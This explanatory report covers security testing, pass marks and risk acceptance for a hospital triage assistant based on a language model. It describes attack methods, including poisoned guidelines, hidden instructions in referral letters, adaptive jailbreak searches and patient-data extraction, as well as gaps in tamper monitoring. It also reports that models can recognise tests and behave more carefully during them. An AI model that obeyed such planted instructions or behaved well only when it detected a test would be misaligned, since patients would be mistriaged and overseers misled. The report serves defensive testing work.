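The hospital could run the first part every three months, including at night and at weekends, when fewer people are available to help. The second part takes more work, so the hospital could run it once a year and after any major change to the servers. If the team misses a pass mark, the hospital should correct the cause and repeat that task within a few weeks, with different people on duty.

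## Testing security and judging the result

Staff use recovery drills to practise coping after the assistant has failed, whereas a security test involves people trying to make it fail, as an attacker would. The hospital needs both before it can decide whether the assistant is fit for use, and it should set the pass marks before it sees any results.

### A test programme based on prEN 18282

Clause 11 of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 covers testing. The free sample shows only the headings, and the full clause, about three pages, is for sale, but the headings give a sensible order of work. The examples below are suggestions for the hospital, not requirements of the draft.

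The clause covers general requirements, then "life cycle triggers", presumably the events that call for a test, and then the kinds of test. The first kind measures resistance to poisoning. A tester could submit 20 false guideline edits through the normal route and count how many the second editor approves. A tester could also put false passages directly into a test copy of the search index, as an intruder on the server would, and count how many reach the model.

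The part on adversarial testing has subclauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker knows. The attacker's knowledge can decide the result, because a tester who knows only what a patient knows can try out phrases, while one who has the weights can search for a harmful wording on their own computer. Anyone can download the hospital's model, so the hospital's testers should have the weights. They should also have the system prompt, because an attacker may steal or guess it.

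CEN-CENELEC's definition of a confidentiality attack covers the extraction of training data, model parameters and system prompts. The hospital's model weights are public, so its main concern is protecting patient information. Testers can invent a patient with an unmistakable diagnosis, then try to make the assistant mention that diagnosis while working on another patient's case.

The heading "Model or algorithm exploitation testing" probably corresponds to the "model flaws" in Article 15. For example, a model may overlook a symptom in the middle of a ten-page letter. Testers would check whether someone could exploit this weakness by padding a letter with harmless text.

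The last kind is composite and red-team testing. A red team gets a goal instead of a list of attacks, and may combine any methods that work. The Binance thieves needed a fake job interview, a malicious file, an AI tool and a deployment permission, so testing any one of these alone would not have revealed the full attack. The hospital could give its red team a nurse's password and ask it to get a seriously ill patient sent to the waiting room.

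Testers can find detailed methods in ETSI's technical report TR 103 910. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, the report has metrics for correctness, robustness, freedom from bias and security, and describes risk-based testing, which puts the most effort where a failure would do the most harm.

ETSI has also planned a specification, TS 104 216, for assessing whether a system conforms to its security standard EN 304 223. The specification was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, so anyone planning an assessment should check whether it has since been published. Without it, assessors must decide for themselves how much evidence each provision needs, and they may disagree.

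### Documents, processes and tests

In the Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Documentation has to show a competent outsider why a measure works. A process description sets out the steps people will follow during operation, even if the application is not running yet. A test report gives the results, the test data and the testers' procedure.

The catalogue has 15 measures for integrity and availability. Six require documentation, six require documentation and a process, and two require only a process. Only one, the load test, requires a test report. An operator has to document its measures for detecting a loss of integrity and describe how it handles reports from users. It could meet this requirement without altering a file to test whether the change is detected.

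The catalogue is much stricter about functional safety, where seven of the 14 measures require tests. Operators must also state how often each error detector may fail and how quickly it must respond. Poretschkin and colleagues intend the catalogue to supplement existing IT security standards, which may explain the difference. Still, a tampered guideline can injure a patient just as a broken sensor can, so the hospital should set the same limits on failure rate and response time for its tamper detectors.

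An audit of documents can show that someone has considered each risk, set a limit and given reasons for it. It can also reveal gaps, such as a backup plan that omits the system prompt, but it can't show that a measure works. An application can pass before it goes into operation, when the assessor judges mainly whether the planned processes for handling later changes would be sufficient. Because the catalogue has to suit every kind of application, it sets no general numerical thresholds, and the assessor has to judge those set by the operator. Assessors may run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's, which Poretschkin and colleagues say gives the assessment a higher level of assurance.

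Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the audit catalogue of the certification company TÜV Austria, which puts measured performance at the centre. It covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. To judge whether a system does its job, the auditors require:

- a precise statistical definition of the situations in which people will use it
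- minimum performance levels that depend on the risk
- a statistical test on independent samples from those situations

For the hospital, the first item might be "adults who arrive at this emergency department". A good result would then say nothing about children.

Schweighofer and colleagues found in their audits that data leakage, where information from the test data influences the system, is a common mistake. The hospital could easily make it with its 200 invented patients. If the developer adjusts the system prompt until all 200 get the right level, the result no longer predicts how well the assistant will perform on new patients. In the AI Act's terms, which CEN-CENELEC adopt, the cases have changed from testing data into validation data, which developers use for tuning. The hospital therefore needs a second set of cases that the developer never sees.

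The TÜV Austria approach gives better evidence of everyday performance, because an auditor gets a measured error rate instead of an argument that the rate should be low. The Fraunhofer catalogue gives operators more guidance on documenting access rights, backups and emergencies. The hospital could use the catalogue's questions and answer as many as possible with tests.

### What 300 tests without a failure show

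Suppose a dangerous error means assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient who needs level 1 or 2. Before launch, the assistant processes real requests without showing its levels to the nurses. Clinicians grade 300 randomly chosen requests from this trial and find no dangerous errors.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

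p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Tests without a dangerous error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors this allows in 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 97 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |

So after 300 perfect results, the assistant could make up to 20 dangerous errors a day. If nurses missed a quarter of them, up to five seriously ill patients a day would wrongly wait. To lower the limit to one error a day, clinicians would have to grade about 6,000 requests. At three minutes each, that is 300 hours of work, or 100 days at 60 requests a day.

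One error in the 300 tests raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The hospital should set the number of tests in advance, because a team that is allowed to discard a bad batch and start again will eventually get one without errors.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Four descriptions of each of the 200 invented patients give 800 test runs, but if the assistant misjudges a patient in one description, it will probably misjudge the same patient in others. The 800 runs therefore provide much less evidence than tests on 800 separate patients would. The invented patients are also not a random sample of real ones.

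### Why attackers break the calculation

The upper limit applies only to requests that resemble the sample. An attacker doesn't pick requests at random.

Suppose that one in 100,000 wordings of a hidden instruction makes the assistant assign level 4 to a patient who needs level 2. A test with 300 random wordings has only a 0.3% chance of finding one that works. An attacker with a copy of the model can try 200,000 wordings in less than 12 days, at five seconds each, and has an 86% chance of finding at least one. Because the attacker then sends only that wording, their success rate could be close to 100%, even though the hospital would have estimated it at below 1% from its test.

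Researchers have repeatedly adapted their attacks to defeat defences that had been tested only against fixed ones. Claude Opus 5, for example, held up much better against Gray Swan's fixed attacks than against Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learned from failures, though the two tests used different scenarios.

More random tests would not solve this problem. The hospital can instead report how much effort an attack took. For example, "two skilled testers with the weights and the system prompt found no way to change an allergy in ten working days" is a useful statement, though an attacker may have more time or a better idea. If the testers succeed on the second day, the hospital has learned that the attack takes little effort.

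Testers can get firm results more easily for limits that ordinary software enforces. If a hypothetical patient record has 120 fields and the assistant may write to only one, a tester can log in as the assistant and try to write to each of the other 119. This takes an afternoon, and the result applies whatever wording an attacker uses to make the model attempt a change. It holds until someone changes the permissions or an attacker finds a flaw in the record system. Testers cannot try every possible referral letter, which is another reason to put the most important limits outside the model.

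### Testing the detectors

The hospital relies on several checks to find tampering, and it can test them by having someone tamper with a test copy of its system that has the same settings as the live one. The tester keeps a list of the changes so that colleagues can undo them, and records how many the checks find and how long that takes.

| What the tester alters | Number of changes | Time limit | Pass mark |
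|---|---|---|---|
| One bit in each of the 30 model files, one file at a time | 30 | Before the model loads | All found |
| Guideline documents, and passages in the search index | 30 of each | Before the model reads them | All found |
| System prompt and settings on disk | 10 | At the next start | All found |
| System prompt in the running software | 10 | 1 hour | All found |
| Log entries, by editing or deleting them | 20 | 24 hours | All found |

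The hospital would probably fail the fourth test at first. Its signature check runs when the assistant starts, so it can't detect a prompt that someone changes in memory afterwards. Running the five invented patients through the assistant every hour might reveal a drastic change but wouldn't reveal a subtle one. To pass, the hospital could have software check every hour that the prompt the model receives matches the approved version.

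If the check finds all 60 altered guidelines and passages, the same formula as before puts the share it misses below 5%. For hash checks, though, the variety of changes matters more than the number, because a second change to the same file adds little. The main danger is that the program skips a folder, which the tester will discover only by altering something in every folder. The number of tests matters more for detectors that judge behaviour, such as prompt-injection filters, because they may catch one case and miss a similar one.

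The tester should mix in an equal number of unaltered files and documents. Otherwise, a detector that always raises an alarm would get a perfect score.

The test should measure both the time from the change to the alarm and the time from the alarm to someone's response. A check may find an altered file within seconds and send an email that nobody reads until Monday. The administrators therefore shouldn't know when the test will take place, and some tests should happen at night or at a weekend.

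A test copy may also get more attention than the live system, so every few months the tester could add a single space to a rarely used guideline in the live collection. This changes the guideline's hash but not its medical content. The assistant should refuse to use the document and alert an administrator.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, its test results will be better than its performance in daily use.

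The hospital's invented patients may be easy for the model to recognise. Real nurses make typing errors and leave out details, while an invented case may be neatly written, have round numbers for every vital sign and arrive at three in the morning. To check whether this matters, the hospital could write 100 cases in two versions, one obviously artificial and one in the style of real notes, and run each version several times. If the levels differ more between the versions than between repeated runs of the same version, the style is affecting the results, though the reason may be something other than recognition, such as the typing errors themselves. If there is no difference, the model may have recognised both versions as tests, or neither.

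The same problem affects tests of hostile letters. A model may ignore a hidden instruction because the situation looks staged, and then follow the same instruction in a letter from a real practice. Test letters should therefore match real ones in layout, length and medical detail, and arrive by the same route. Tests that try to write to forbidden fields don't have this problem, because the record system checks permissions without involving the model.

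### Who should test

ETSI requires security testing before deployment and recommends using independent testers with skills relevant to AI. It also recommends that developers share their test findings with operators. The hospital should ask the model's publisher for these findings, since they may show where to start testing.

Independence matters most in choosing the test cases and judging the results. The assistant's developer knows it best and can help the testers find its weak points, but shouldn't decide whether it has passed. The team also needs a clinician, because a security specialist may not notice that a small change in wording has hidden a heart attack.

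Outside testers may want the hospital to hire them again, which could bias their report. One safeguard is to have them send the full report directly to whoever will accept the remaining risk, before the project team can edit it. A hospital that can't afford outside testers could exchange testers with another hospital.

### When a change requires new tests

ETSI (2026) argues that point-in-time audits are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. In January 2026 it announced TS 104 008, a specification for continuous auditing. According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026), each audit cycle starts on a fixed date or after an event, such as a model update, a shift in the data or an unusual result. Software collects evidence such as logs and test results, compares it with set thresholds and updates the system's status. The provider can review the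 results itself or open them to outside auditors.

This method suits anything that software can measure, such as whether the 200 invented patients still get the right levels. It can't replace a red team, whose members have to think of attacks that nobody has yet turned into a measurement. The hospital therefore needs to decide which changes require people as well:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
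| New model, or a new or converted version of the weights | Everything |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an existing one | Forbidden writes, hostile letters, red-team exercise |
| New system prompt or settings | All 200 cases, hostile letters |
| New serving software | All 200 cases, tamper detectors, load test |
| Edited guideline | Cases that use the guideline |
| Newly published attack | That attack, adapted to the hospital's system |
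| A year without any of these | Everything |

ETSI similarly recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. The entry for published attacks works only if someone follows the research. Poretschkin and colleagues ask operators to have a process for this. If the hospital can't follow the research alone, several hospitals could share one specialist.

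### Pass marks for the hospital

Besides the detector tests, the hospital could set the following pass marks:

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| 20 false edits submitted through the normal route | Second editor rejects all 20 |
| 300 random real requests | No patient who needs level 1 or 2 gets a 4 or 5 |
| Attempts to write to every forbidden field | Record system rejects all of them |
| Two testers write hostile letters for ten days | No forbidden entry in a record; the fixed rule still sends every patient with certain vital signs to a doctor |
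| 50 attempts to reveal an invented patient's data | Nothing revealed |
| Five-day red-team exercise in a test copy, starting from a nurse's password | Staff stop the attack before it would have sent more than 10 patients to wait |

The second pass mark is lenient because it allows up to 20 dangerous errors a day. It makes sense only as a condition for starting at one desk, where nurses keep assigning their own levels first while clinicians grade more requests.

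If the assistant fails a test, the hospital has to fix the cause and test again with new attacks. Suppose a letter gets through because of a certain sentence, and the developer adds a filter for that sentence. Sending the same letter again would show only that the filter recognises it, so the testers should get a few more days to find a way around the filter.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Some risk will remain even after the assistant passes every test. For example, the testers in the ten-day exercise might find a letter that turns a 2 into a 4 for a patient with normal vital signs. The assistant would still meet the pass marks, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

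Poretschkin and colleagues have operators summarize the remaining risks in each area, such as security or reliability, and rate them as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. An application does not count as trustworthy if it has an unacceptable risk in any area that needs medium or high protection. If all such areas have only negligible risks, it does. For non-negligible but acceptable risks, the operator has to show that they are practically unavoidable because reducing them would conflict with another goal, and explain why that goal matters more.

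The catalogue's rule is stricter than it may seem. Determining each level twice, with and without the referral letter, would stop a hostile letter from moving a patient down the queue, so the hospital could not call that risk unavoidable on the grounds that the assistant has to read the letters to be accurate. It would have to adopt this remedy or something equally good, and then assess the delays that false urgency could cause.

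ETSI accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite all controls. When developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell operators, and operators must tell users. The nurses should therefore know that a referral letter can mislead the assistant.

Poretschkin and colleagues say an organisation needs an authority that confirms the outcome and takes responsibility for the remaining risks. In a hospital, the medical director seems the best choice. The head of IT is responsible for the system but not for the patients, and the project leader has an interest in finishing on time. For each risk, the director should sign a statement that says what could happen, how many patients it could affect, why the hospital accepts it and when the acceptance expires. The expiry date matters because an attack that takes ten days of skilled work now may take an hour next year. Patients bear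 most of the risk but have no part in the decision, so it would be fair to include a patient representative in the discussion.

### Checklists and safety cases

An assessor can judge a system with a checklist of measures that should be in place, or with a safety case, which is a written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

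Checklists take little effort to use, different assessors can apply them in much the same way, and they prevent people from forgetting something obvious. But they cover each measure separately, so an operator can tick every item and still have a security gap between two measures.

A safety case can reveal such a gap. Suppose the hospital claims that one false guideline will never send more than 10 patients wrongly to the waiting room. The argument might run as follows:

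1. If an intruder alters a guideline on the server, the hash check finds it before the model reads it. The evidence is the test in which the check found all 60 changes.
2. If someone submits a false guideline through the normal route, the second editor rejects it. The evidence is the test with 20 false edits.
3. If the second editor approves it by mistake, the hospital notices before it has affected more than 10 patients.

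There is no evidence for the third point. Once an editor has approved the false guideline, the hospital signs it and the hash check accepts it. The invented patients might reveal the mistake, but the assistant needs 40 hours to go through all 200 of them. In the worst case, about two patients an hour would be wrongly sent to wait, or more than 80 in that time. Twenty rejected edits are also weak evidence for the second point, since the editor could still miss up to 14% of false edits.

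On a checklist, the hospital could tick "second editor approves changes", "software checks hashes" and "test cases run every hour". The safety case shows that the hospital should also run the relevant test cases before it publishes an edited guideline, and write a new test case if none exists. This is manageable with at most 20 edits a day.

The people who write safety cases usually want the system approved, and reviewers can miss a bad assumption in a long, well-written argument. Reviewing a safety case takes more skill and time than reviewing a checklist, and reviewers may check the evidence for each claim without asking which claims are missing. One remedy is to pay a reviewer to look for flaws in the argument, as a red team does with the system.

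The Fraunhofer catalogue combines the two approaches. Operators work through a fixed list of measures and then have to argue that these are sufficient together. The hospital could do the same on a smaller scale by using ETSI's provisions as a checklist for the whole assistant and writing safety cases only for the few claims on which patients' lives depend, such as the limit of 10 patients per false guideline.
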